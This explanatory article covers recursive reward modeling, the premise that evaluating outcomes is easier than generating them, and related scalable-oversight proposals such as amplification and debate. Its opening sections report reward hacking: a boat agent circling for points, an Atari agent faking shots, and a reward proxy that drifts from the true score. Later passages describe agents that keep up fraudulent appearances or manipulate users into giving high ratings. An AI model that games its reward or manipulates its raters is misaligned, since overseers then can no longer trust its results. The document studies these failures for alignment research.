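# Recursive reward modeling and the premise that evaluation is easier than generation

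## What problem was recursive reward modeling meant to solve?

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge on their own. People first train AI systems on simpler tasks, then use those systems to help judge the work of the next, more capable system. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as part of a wider research direction at DeepMind, an AI laboratory.

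Recursive reward modeling is a method in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike and colleagues narrow this to the question of how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. An agent here is a system that takes a sequence of actions, such as moves in a game or clicks in a web browser. The user is the one person whose intentions the agent should follow.

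### Tasks that come without a score

Recursive reward modeling builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and receives a reward, a number that reflects how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) so that it collects more reward over time. Games are well suited to reinforcement learning because their rules already include a score. Tasks like answering email or running a business have no built-in score, so somebody has to write a scoring rule by hand, and such rules are easy to get wrong.

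In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike described an agent that OpenAI had trained to race a boat around a track in a video game. The game awards points for running over buoys along the course, and in one small lagoon the buoys kept reappearing. The boat circled there, collecting points, and never finished the race. Leike compared this with Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. No human would have made that move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. Both systems did something a person wouldn't do, but only Move 37 served the goal of the task. Training systems to act like people would rule out both behaviors, so the developer has to convey the goal instead.

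### Learning the goal from ratings

Reward modeling is a way to convey it without writing it down, and it has three steps. First, the user rates outcomes, for instance by watching two clips of the agent's behavior and picking the better one. Second, a neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, so that it can also score behavior the user has never seen. Third, the agent trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's predictions standing in for a game score. (Researchers now more often speak of reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

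The steps happen at the same time, so the user rates the agent's newer behavior as it changes, and the reward model updates. In the Atari game Hero, a player earns points by shooting spiders. One agent learned to stand close to a spider, begin a shot and then turn so that the shot missed. The reward model had learned to give credit when a shot seemed about to hit, so it rewarded the agent each time even though the spider survived. A person who is still watching can notice this and correct the ratings. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that shows what can happen without that correction. Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward rose during training while the real game score fell sharply.

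Leike and colleagues separate *what* to achieve from *how* to achieve it. The user supplies the "what" by judging outcomes, and the reinforcement learning algorithm finds the "how", which requires working out which of many earlier actions led to a good outcome. This is the credit assignment problem, and it is often the hard part of a task. In the 2019 interview, Leike gave the example of a backflip, which he could recognize in a video of an agent but couldn't do himself.

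Other ways of teaching an agent require more from the user. If the user demonstrates the task, they have to be able to do it, and even a perfect imitator only performs as well as the person it copies. If the user instead rates each action, they don't need to be able to do the task, but they have to handle credit assignment themselves by knowing which actions will pay off later. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from someone's behavior, but behavior alone doesn't determine the goal. For example, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. Reward modeling only requires the user to judge the result, so the user's skill at the task doesn't limit the agent's.

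Reward modeling also saves labor. Reinforcement learning algorithms can need weeks of real-time play to learn a single Atari game, and a reward model can rate every moment of that play, which no person could do. Because the reward model is separate from the agent, developers can check it against the user's ratings and later use a more capable agent in the same setup.

### The two assumptions

Leike and colleagues state two assumptions behind their approach. The first is "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." They argue that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning handles fuzzy concepts well, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it has enough labeled examples.

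They add a short existence argument. Let *H* be the set of all histories (records of the agent's actions and observations) in which the agent avoids every misbehavior that a badly specified goal could encourage. If *H* isn't empty, then rewarding the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to *H* makes every optimal policy stay inside *H*. This shows only that a correct reward function exists. A reward model would still need to be able to represent that function, learn it from a reasonable amount of feedback, and generalize correctly to behavior that nobody has rated. The trained agent would then have to come close enough to the optimal policy.

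Evidence on the first assumption was mixed in 2018. Atari games are a convenient test because experimenters can hide the true score from the algorithm and later compare it with the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues did this for nine games. The learned reward tracked the true score well in some, such as Beamrider and Hero, and poorly in others, such as Breakout and Private Eye. Hero is also the game with the spider trick, so a learned reward can evidently match the true score well on average and still contain loopholes. Whether developers can stop agents from exploiting such errors in practice is one of the biggest open questions, and possibly reward modeling's greatest weakness, according to Leike and colleagues.

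The second assumption is the evaluation premise. Leike (2019) states it most plainly in the slides *Scalable agent alignment*: "For many tasks, evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." The 2018 wording limits it to tasks "we want to solve". "Easier" can mean less labor, less effort or fewer insights. It can also have a more formal sense, by analogy with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The premise does not cover all tasks, and Leike and colleagues name yes-or-no questions as an exception.

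The premise only compares the difficulty of evaluation and generation, and doesn't imply that a person can do either. Judging a design may take a tenth of the effort of producing it and still be more than anyone can manage. In that case the premise holds, but plain reward modeling still fails.

### Where an unaided judge fails

Leike and colleagues list five reasons why a person may be unable to judge an outcome directly.

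The domain may be extremely technical, like x86 machine code, the raw instructions that a common family of processors executes, which very few people can read well enough to say what a program does. It may be highly complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein, or very high-dimensional, like the internal activations of a neural network, the many numbers it computes between input and output. The effects may be delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an existing ecosystem. Or the domain may be "otherwise unfamiliar to humans", a catch-all for which the paper gives no example.

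The list groups quite different obstacles together. With machine code, a protein or a network's activations, the evidence exists but the person can't understand it unaided, so a good summary or explanation might be enough. With the gene, most of the evidence doesn't exist yet when the user has to give a rating. Whoever helps the user has to predict what will happen, and the user has to decide whether to believe the prediction.

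Other researchers faced the same limit at about this time. Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, had posed the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer must judge a decision when evidence about its quality is hidden in the process that produced it. For example, a painting may look original to someone who doesn't know which pictures the system copied. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by giving subquestions to copies of the current AI system, and the system then learns to give the resulting answer directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information.

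Irving and colleagues sort tasks into three levels. The first is tasks people can demonstrate, such as classifying an image. The second is tasks people can't do but can judge, and their example is again a backflip, by a robot whose movements don't map onto a human body. Plain reward modeling can handle these two levels but not the third, where the behavior is too hard to understand without help, or an answer has a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice.

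Christiano and colleagues call the tasks at the top "beyond human scale", giving examples such as economic policy, advancing the frontier of science and managing the security of a large computer network. Someone could perhaps judge an economic policy by watching growth for several years, but an agent would learn very slowly from such feedback. Developers tend instead to find a short-term measure that correlates with what they want. User-reported satisfaction, the example Christiano and colleagues use, is easy to measure and may well be a decent proxy for long-term benefit to society until an agent trains hard to maximize it. The agent may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

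The same thing can happen in reward modeling, and nothing in the procedure would reveal it. A user who can't tell a good outcome from one that only looks good can still give ratings. The reward model learns to predict those ratings, including the mistaken ones, and the agent gets better at earning high ratings.

Leike and colleagues therefore want to apply reward modeling recursively, with agents from an earlier round helping the user evaluate in the next. In the 2019 interview, Leike described an agent that designs a computer chip and outputs a plan too complicated for even an expert in chip design to understand fully. The expert could still say which properties matter, such as how many operations per second the chip performs or how it handles heat, and a separate helper agent could report on each.

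Leike thought even this method would probably be poorly suited to some tasks, and that moral philosophy might be one of them. A user could judge whether a book on the subject was novel or interesting, but Leike didn't know how anyone would evaluate whether it moved their values in the right direction.

### A research direction, not a plan

In *New safety research agenda*, Vika (2018) announced the DeepMind paper on the forum LessWrong on 20 November 2018. In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether the idea was a subset of Christiano's program. Christiano answered that it fits his framework, though as he understood it the DeepMind group had arrived at it mostly independently. The paper classes recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling where Christiano and colleagues had used supervised learning. Leike later said that much of the related work focused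 on systems that answer questions, while his team wanted to train agents that act in the world.

Leike and colleagues offer the proposal as a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can scale. They write that success is not guaranteed and that readers should not take the proposal for "a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment". They address only the technical problem of aligning one agent with one user, and leave out whose preferences an agent should serve, how to weigh different users against each other, and when an agent ought to disobey.

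A year later, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the recursive part was still "basically only in the idea stage". His team had spent its time building prototypes of ordinary, one-step reward modeling. He said that if the single step didn't work, there was no hope of building a whole tree out of it.

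## How do AI assistants extend what a person can evaluate?

Recursive reward modeling differs from the one-step method only in how the user arrives at a rating. Before the user judges a difficult result, an agent trained on an easier task examines the result and reports on it.

### From one agent to the next

Leike and colleagues number the agents in the order of their training: A1, A2, A3 and so on. In general, agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate agent A(k). The procedure runs as follows:

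1. The user trains A1 by ordinary reward modeling. A1's task is to help judge the kind of result that A2 will produce, and the user can tell unaided whether A1 does this well.
2. A2 attempts its own task, which is harder. A1 examines the results and helps the user rate them.
3. A reward model learns to predict the ratings that the user gives with A1's help.
4. A2 trains by reinforcement learning to score well on those predictions.
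5. A2 takes over as the assistant, and the user repeats steps 2 to 4 to train A3.

Only the last agent in the chain does the user's task. The others learn to help with evaluation, so each assistant's task differs from that of the agent it helps evaluate.

Leike gave a chess example in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. Suppose computers couldn't detect checkmate automatically, and an amateur had to decide whether the agent had won. The amateur knows the rules but can't quickly see whether the king is trapped. A helper agent could color the squares that are under attack. The amateur could check the coloring one square at a time, using only the rules, and would then find it much easier to see whether the king has anywhere to go. They would still have to check whether another piece can block the attack or capture the attacker. The helper learns only to color squares, and the amateur's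 better judgments train a different agent to play chess.

Leike and colleagues require the assistant's task to be simpler and narrower in domain than the task of the agent it helps the user judge. Otherwise the assistant would be as hard to judge as the agent, and adding it would not help.

The user plans such a chain from the top down and trains it from the bottom up. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that he would start with the final task and list the aspects of success he cared about. Helping him evaluate each aspect would become a subtask. He would then ask how to evaluate each subtask's output, and continue until he reached tasks he could judge directly. For the computer chip, one helper would write a document about the chip's thermal properties. That document would also be hard to judge, so he would break down its evaluation too. He would train the helpers at the bottom first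 and move up a level once he was happy with them.

A task usually has several aspects, so the numbered sequence simplifies what Leike pictured as a large tree of agents. Branches can also share an agent. For example, one that checks arithmetic could help with both a thermal report and a cost estimate.

### Forms of help

Leike and colleagues give a non-exhaustive list of four ways assistants can help the user: providing relevant background information, summarizing large amounts of data, interpreting the internals of the agent under evaluation, and solving sub-problems that the user has split off.

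Some kinds of help require more trust from the user than others. A benchmark result for a chip adds a fact and leaves the judgment to the user. A summary of a year of network logs replaces logs the user mostly won't read, so the user has to trust that the assistant left out nothing important. When an assistant solves a sub-problem, it may give the user a finished verdict, such as "this proof is correct".

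Interpreting an agent's internals gives the user information about how it reached its result. Suppose an agent reports that a program is safe. It may have traced what the code does, or it may have learned that programs with tidy comments usually got a good rating. The report could read the same in both cases, so the user would have to look inside the agent to tell which happened. But Leike and colleagues think people can't judge a network's internal activations unaided, so an assistant that interprets them would probably need assistants of its own during training.

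### Judging a research paper

In one example from Leike and colleagues, an agent performs a series of experiments and writes a research paper about them. They would train another agent to review the paper by checking whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper reports the results accurately and is novel, interesting, clear and well written.

They don't specify who judges each of these checks. Under the general procedure, the user has to judge them, with help from further assistants on any check the user can't judge alone. The following table fills in the example with reports that a reviewing agent might give.

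| Check | What the assistant might report | How the user could judge the report |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments performed correctly | Suspected errors in the code or data, with their locations | With a further assistant, which might trace one suspected error or rerun one experiment |
| Results accurately reflected | Each claim in the paper next to the measurements behind it | Directly, one claim at a time |
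| Novel | The most similar earlier papers | Directly for the papers listed, but only another search would reveal a missing one |
| Clear and well written | Passages that are hard to follow | Directly, by reading those passages |
| Interesting | Questions that the result would help to answer | Directly, from the user's own interests |

Some checks reduce the user's problem more than others. Someone who couldn't follow the whole paper could still compare a number in the text with a number in a data file. Deciding whether an experiment was sound may take expertise even after an assistant has pointed to the suspicious line, so the recursion has to go down another level. When checking novelty, the user can easily see that a listed paper is similar, but can't tell from a short list whether the assistant searched well or badly.

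The user then has to combine the reports into one evaluation. Leike's 2019 slides show a similar checklist, which also includes the correctness of proofs, with the answers "yes", "N/A" and a thumbs-up. Neither the slides nor the 2018 paper gives a formula for combining the answers. If the reward were a fixed formula, such as the average of five scores, the author agent could make up for a botched experiment with excellent prose. A user who reads the reports can instead treat a botched experiment as disqualifying, and would prefer a sound paper in plain prose to an elegant one that is wrong. After many such comparisons, the reward model should learn how much each aspect matters without anyone specifying the weights.

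The author agent may produce far more papers during training than the user and the assistants could examine with care. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike described distilling the whole tree of helper agents and people into one reward model, which predicts the judgment the tree would have reached. The author agent trains on those predictions, so the user and the assistants only have to examine a sample of the papers fully. The reward model's task is difficult because the assistants may have needed hours with the code to find an error, and the model has to predict their finding without doing that work.

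The reviewing agent learns from the same sessions. In each one, the user rates the paper with the help of the review, which trains the author agent, and rates the review in light of the paper, which trains the reviewer. If the user rewards reviews for sounding thorough, the reviewer will learn to sound thorough, and the user's ratings of the papers will become less reliable.

### Novels and companies

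The other example in the 2018 paper is writing a fantasy novel. The assistants summarize the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess how well the prose flows. Leike and colleagues call each of these jobs strictly simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and produces much less text. They also note that most educated people could do these jobs.

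The novel is an easier case than the research paper because the user could judge it unaided. But reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long. The assistants save time, and the user can always check one by reading the chapters it summarized. A user who lacks the expertise to understand the original material can't check an assistant this way.

Leike and colleagues also compare their method with a company in which each manager only has to evaluate their own direct reports, raising or lowering salaries accordingly. Other teams help with these evaluations, and managers are in turn judged on how their teams perform. This continues up to the chief executive, who gives instructions to the managers below. The user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate, and instructs the chief executive. If everyone is very competent, such a company can solve problems that no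 single person could solve, or even evaluate on short timescales.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), which proposes that people judge critiques of critiques, uses a similar analogy. Its managers evaluate their subordinates' assessments and leave the complex details alone, whereas the manager in the 2018 analogy still evaluates the work itself, with other teams' help. In a real company, a manager can usually assume that colleagues in another team aren't trying to mislead them. Both analogies rely on this assumption, but it may not hold for AI assistants, because competence alone doesn't guarantee it.

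### Training the agents together

A practical problem with training the agents one after another is that the reviewing agent has to learn to review before the author agent has written any papers. It can practice on papers by human authors, but an author agent trained to maximize a reward model's score may make mistakes that humans rarely make.

Leike and colleagues therefore think it might make more sense in practice to train all the agents jointly, so that each one learns on the kind of material it will be given. As the author agent's papers change, the reviewing agent reviews the new ones and the user rates those reviews. In ordinary reward modeling, the user keeps giving feedback during training for the same reason, because agents learn to exploit a reward model that is no longer updated.

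The agents may also share parameters, or be copies of one agent playing different roles in an adversarial game. One model would write the paper in one role and look for its flaws in another. This would make the reviewer as skilled as the author, which matters if the author's mistakes are subtle. One risk is that two copies of a model will tend to overlook the same things.

If the assistant is a copy of the agent it helps to judge, it is no longer the weaker of the two, so the recursion depends entirely on the assistant having an easier *task*. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) similarly preferred to describe the wider problem as supervising agents on hard tasks, where people often describe it as supervising an agent smarter than themselves. He considered the two descriptions roughly equivalent, since hard tasks need smart agents, but found his clearer.

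### What is left for the user

The user does a smaller share of the evaluation at each higher level. Leike and colleagues describe the user's feedback as increasingly leveraged, meaning that it becomes more abstract or coarse-grained and automated systems fill in the details. They say the user should hand over a part of the work only once they are confident that the assistants do it competently.

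Doing a smaller share of each evaluation doesn't necessarily reduce the user's total work. If every evaluation has five aspects and the tree is three levels deep, there are 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 helper tasks, and the user must supply ratings for each unless branches share helpers. (Leike spoke of "lots of little humans in the loop" of the tree.) The user saves effort because no single judgment is very large and each trained helper can keep working without them.

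Someone also has to decide how to break an evaluation into aspects. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that he imagined a human expert writing the breakdown for each task, and that this could probably work for many tasks at a depth of about three or five. Beyond that, people might not know how to break the evaluation down, and an agent would have to learn to propose breakdowns, which he placed in the very far future.

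Leike, Wu and Yeh at OpenAI later wrote that they ultimately wanted assistants that people can trust to do all the cognitive labor of evaluation, so that people can concentrate on communicating their preferences. In the research-paper example, the user would no longer trace errors in the code and would mainly decide how much such an error should count.

In the comments on Vika's announcement of the 2018 paper, Wei Dai raised a difficulty with relying on the user in this way. People make sensible judgments in a narrow range of situations, and a very capable AI system might change the user's surroundings enough to take the user outside that range. Leike agreed that the problem was important. Users would have to notice when their judgment had become unreliable, and then ask for more help or use some other process. But he said the problem was outside the scope of the paper, which deals with aligning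 one agent to one user.

Dai didn't think the two could be separated so easily. He imagined a user who gives reasonable answers about their preferences in familiar cases, and a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses in all others. An agent that faithfully pursued those preferences in very unfamiliar situations would count as aligned on a naive definition, but many people would find that unacceptable. Assistants could help by translating a strange situation into terms the user understands, or they could make the problem worse by encouraging the user to give confident ratings on matters where they have no settled preference.

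### A plan and its largest weakness

Another commenter in the same thread thought the proposal was a way to divide up problems. An agent asked for 1+2+3+4 would split it into 1+2 and 3+4, then add the results. The commenter couldn't see how this matched the description in the paper. Leike replied that the example sounded like a different method, in which a system imitates an expert's reasoning. In recursive reward modeling, the agent just tries to do its task, and only the *evaluation* is divided.

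He explained this with an example in which one agent, A2, proposes a plan and another, A1, proposes the plan's largest weakness. The user decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then takes that into account when judging the plan. (The agents are numbered here as in the paper; his comment reverses the numbers.)

Suppose A2 proposes to move a hospital's patient records to new software over one weekend. The plan runs to 200 pages and the user sees nothing wrong with it. A1 replies that the plan has no way of going back to the old software if the new system fails on Monday morning. The user may never have thought of this, but can now look in the plan for a way back. If there is none, the user rates the plan poorly, and A2 learns to include one next time. If A1 has overlooked a perfectly good fallback on page 140, the user gives A1 a poor rating for its criticism. (Finding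 page 140 may take help as well.)

Leike then simplified the user's judgment to pass or fail. A2 wins if the plan passes despite the weakness A1 names, and A1 wins if the plan fails. To be sure of winning, A2 needs a plan that would survive any objection A1 could raise. The paper relates this condition to formulas in complexity theory.

The simplified game gives A1 a different incentive from the agent that reviews research papers. The reviewing agent earns a good rating for a good review, even one that finds nothing wrong. In the pass-or-fail game, A1 wins only when the plan fails, so it has a reason to exaggerate weaknesses, and the game works only if the user recognizes the exaggeration. Leike pointed out that real judgments don't have to be pass or fail. A user who rates how real and how serious a weakness is can give A1 credit for describing a minor flaw as minor.

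### Amplification and debate

The mix-up over decomposition was understandable because the related proposals are superficially similar. Leike wrote in the thread that when his group developed their own idea, they had thought Christiano's iterated amplification was quite different. They had taken it to mean imitating expert reasoning, which the 2018 paper lists as an alternative.

Leike and colleagues illustrate that alternative with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats per year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. Multiplying the three answers gives a rough estimate. Christiano and colleagues implemented amplification this way, with copies of the AI system answering the subquestions. In their experiments, a hand-written program took the person's place. At first the system answers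 at random, so it learns to answer only the questions the person can answer alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the system then learns to answer too.

An agent trained by recursive reward modeling could answer the pineapple question by any method, such as using shipping records that the expert had never heard of. It would give an estimate with an explanation. Assistants would check the parts of the explanation, such as whether the records cover every port, and the user would rate the answer as a whole.

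Leike and colleagues see a trade-off between imitating expert reasoning and recursive reward modeling. A system that imitates expert reasoning is meant to be easier to understand and trust, since its answers come from steps that an expert chose. But it may perform worse, depending on how good the expert's reasoning is and whether evaluation is easier than generation for the task. The two approaches differ less than this suggests. Christiano and colleagues point out that their trained system may solve a problem in a totally different way from the person's breakdown, which only serves to produce training data. Users of recursive reward modeling can also give feedback on an agent's reasoning if they can understand it.

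Using a reward model doesn't distinguish the two methods either. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from the assisted person and train the system to maximize it. In the thread under Vika's post, Christiano described iterated amplification as a general framework with two parts. An *amplification* procedure makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting up a task and calling on the agent for each piece. A *distillation* procedure then trains an efficient agent from the stronger but slower result, and that agent is used in the next round of amplification.

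Recursive reward modeling fits this framework if the amplified system is the user together with an assistant, and distillation is training a reward model and then the next agent. Christiano hoped that in any such method, amplification would keep the system aligned, distillation would also keep it aligned as long as the teacher was smart enough compared with the student, and amplification would produce teachers that were smart enough. For recursive reward modeling, the last condition means that a user helped by A1 must be able to judge A2 well enough. Christiano liked the framework because it split the problem into two that looked easier, but he expected at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

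Leike had also listed debate as an instance of amplification. Christiano disagreed because debate doesn't obviously have the two parts, but he and Irving believed that debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail.

Debate is a zero-sum game between two agents. Irving and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who argue about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

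In debate, the two agents arguing for Alaska and Bali follow one line of argument instead of listing everything that matters about each place, and each has a reason to steer toward the other's weakest point. In recursive reward modeling, the user evaluates the outcome one aspect at a time, and the list of aspects has to be complete. Leike's game, in which A2 proposes a plan and A1 points out its largest weakness, is closer to debate, as he acknowledged. It still differs from debate in that A1 doesn't have to offer a better plan, and Leike noted that the human stays closer in the loop and that the agents aren't limited to text.

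| Method | What gets divided | What the person does | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling | The evaluation of a finished result | Rates the result with the help of assistants | A reward model of the assisted ratings |
| Iterated amplification, as first implemented | The question itself | Chooses subquestions and combines the answers | The combined answers |
| Debate | Nothing in advance; the agents choose which point to argue | Decides which agent won | Winning or losing |

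Debate and reward modeling also differ in how they evaluate actions in the world. For a system that operates a robot, Irving and colleagues would hold one debate for every action during training. A user of reward modeling instead rates the outcome, however many actions led to it.

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a dishonest agent will lose to an honest one. Recursive reward modeling doesn't need a second agent with a rival answer, but it does assume that evaluating the assistants' help is easier than producing it, because the user must recognize good help at every level.

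## Does the evaluation premise justify the recursion?

Leike and colleagues (2018) argue in a single step that if evaluating outcomes is easier than producing behavior, recursive reward modeling would build up a hierarchy of increasingly capable agents. How far this follows depends partly on what "easier" means, and the term has several possible readings in the paper.

### What "easier" means

The readings can give different answers for the same task. Checking a completed sudoku takes less labor and less insight than solving it, because solving takes many trial entries and checking only means looking for repeated digits. The author of a long proof may have needed years to find its central idea. A reader needs no new idea to follow the proof, but following it can still take months of labor. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit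 numbers, where checking the answer takes about as much work as doing the addition.

Wei also describes tasks that take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), but finding out whether it helps would take years. These examples compare checking with proposing something, whereas the premise compares it with producing correct behavior. Finding a diet that improves health might take the same years of trials. This makes the diet a weaker counterexample than it looks, but it is still a practical problem that an agent can make proposals much faster than anyone can test them.

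Whether a user has the insight to judge a result matters more to the recursion than how long the judgment takes. If judging a result takes 100 hours instead of 10, training takes much more human time, but the reward model learns from those judgments and can then evaluate many other results. If the user lacks an idea that the judgment requires, extra hours may not help at all.

Leike and colleagues themselves name yes-or-no questions as the exception to the premise. If an agent says that a program has no security flaw, the user can check this only by answering the question again. Leike and colleagues think the premise holds again once the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. An explanation for "yes" can direct the user to the flawed line. But an explanation for "no" is harder to check because it has to cover every line of the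 program.

### The analogy with complexity theory

Leike and colleagues, following Irving and colleagues, make the comparison more formal with logical formulas. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent proposes a behavior *x* and the user decides whether it passes. If φ(*x*) means "*x* passes", the agent has to find an *x* that makes this formula true:

∃*x*. φ(*x*)  ("there is an *x* that passes")

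An assistant adds a second variable:

∃*x* ∀*y*. φ(*x*, *y*)  ("there is an *x* that passes against every *y*")

In the hospital example, *x* is the plan for moving the patient records, *y* is an objection, and φ(*x*, *y*) is true if the plan survives the objection. Each further level of recursion adds another switch between "there is" and "for every".

The one-level formula corresponds to a class of problems called NP. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. If the points are 20 towns, there are up to 61 quadrillion possible round trips, but checking one only requires following 20 roads and ticking off the towns. The class P contains the problems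 that a computer can *solve* in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

Leike and colleagues argue that the belief that P and NP differ supports the premise. They also argue that the recursion could cover a very general space of tasks, as suggested by the fact that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of switches between "for all" and "there exists".

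But the analogy idealizes both the user and the assistant. In the formula, φ represents the user's judgment, which is always correct, quick, and either yes or no. "For every *y*" covers all possible objections, whereas a trained assistant offers one. The user can conclude that the plan survives them all only if the assistant has found the best possible objection.

Even with a perfect judge, a difference between P and NP would support the premise only loosely. It would mean that no method quickly solves *every* case of certain problems. It wouldn't show that typical cases are hard, or how much harder finding a solution is than checking one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, is a stronger claim about that gap. In 3-SAT, for example, a solver must choose yes or no for each of many variables so that every condition on a list holds. The hypothesis implies that the time needed to solve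 such problems grows exponentially in the worst case.

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that two of the three specialists who agreed to check the result had helped formulate the hypothesis. If the specialists confirm the result, P and NP could still differ, but finding a solution would be closer in difficulty to checking one than most researchers had assumed.

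A larger difficulty is that for many tasks, nobody could write down a φ. One commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) gives the example of choosing the best refrigerator by one's own long-term values. An AI system could supply a "proof" that one model was best, but the buyer might not understand their own values well enough to spot a false assumption in it. The commenter concludes that most real-world problems lie outside NP. Another replies that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense, because nobody can describe a computation that would solve it, even slowly. On that view, which seems right, complexity theory is of little use for judging such tasks, and the evidence for the premise has to come from the tasks themselves.

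### Leike's case for the premise

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike offers everyday evidence that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators can tell who is ahead in soccer or the video game StarCraft without being able to play nearly as well as the players. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend much less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If employers learned nothing from these judgments, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

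Leike explains the sport example as a selection effect, since people wouldn't watch a competition they couldn't follow. Something similar may apply to phones and jobs, because people prefer to pay for work they can judge. He mentions that buyers can't judge nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and the market for them is often full of poor products. The premise is only that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, and his examples do show this. They are weaker evidence about tasks that nobody chose for being easy to judge, and recursive reward modeling is meant for such tasks.

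Alignment research is the task Leike cares most about. He argues that if evaluating it were no easier than producing it, human researchers would struggle too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. This is a fair point about human research, but it applies only partly to AI systems. A colleague's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but reinforcement learning can directly favor proposals that reviewers approve, whether or not they are correct.

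Leike thinks recursive reward modeling only has to scale far enough for people to supervise a lot of alignment research. He doesn't expect it to scale indefinitely.

### What the peer-review figures show

Leike's most quantitative evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Leike calls this rate incredibly high, given the difference in effort.

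Two committees that never read the papers would also agree quite often, because both would reject most of them. If each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers at random, both accept a given paper with probability *a*² and both reject it with probability (1 − *a*)². Their expected agreement is

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Leike doesn't give the acceptance rate, but it can be estimated from other figures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS ran this experiment in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. If the acceptance rate is *a*, then papers accepted by the first committee and rejected by the second make up about *a*/2 of submissions, and papers with the opposite result make up another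 *a*/2. The total rate of disagreement is therefore about *a*, so the acceptance rate must be about 23–25%.

At that acceptance rate, two committees choosing at random would agree on about 63–65% of papers. The real committees' agreement was a little over a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement. A committee that rejected every paper would agree with a real one on 75–77% of papers, almost matching the figure that impressed Leike.

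He also compares the 77% with agreement of 70–80% among people who rated AI outputs for OpenAI. If those people were choosing between two outputs, chance would give only 50%, so their agreement was probably the better result. Another figure, 94% agreement on accepting papers in the top categories, is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. If it counts every submission, and only 3% reached those categories, chance would also give 94%.

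The reviews still carry some information. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 50% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 25% for a paper picked at random. In training, random disagreements like these would partly average out over many ratings, but weaknesses that all reviewers share would not. NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line, so training an agent on their verdicts would do little to make the unchecked lines correct.

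### AI research and AI mathematics in 2026

Kirgis and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the research-paper example in the 2018 proposal. They gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and computing time for experiments. The agents used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and handled all the engineering. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and were confident in their verdicts.

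These judges knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. But the papers had serious faults. One agent tested a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The experiment suggests that people can judge AI research when they know the subject very well. It doesn't show that judging takes little time, since the judges had already spent months on the same question and careful grading took days. In recursive reward modeling, the assistants would have to make up for the evaluator's lack of such preparation.

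The agents in the experiment sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which were something like assistants. Over about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human judges later found, such as hand-picked test cases, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents gave all the complaints similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats.

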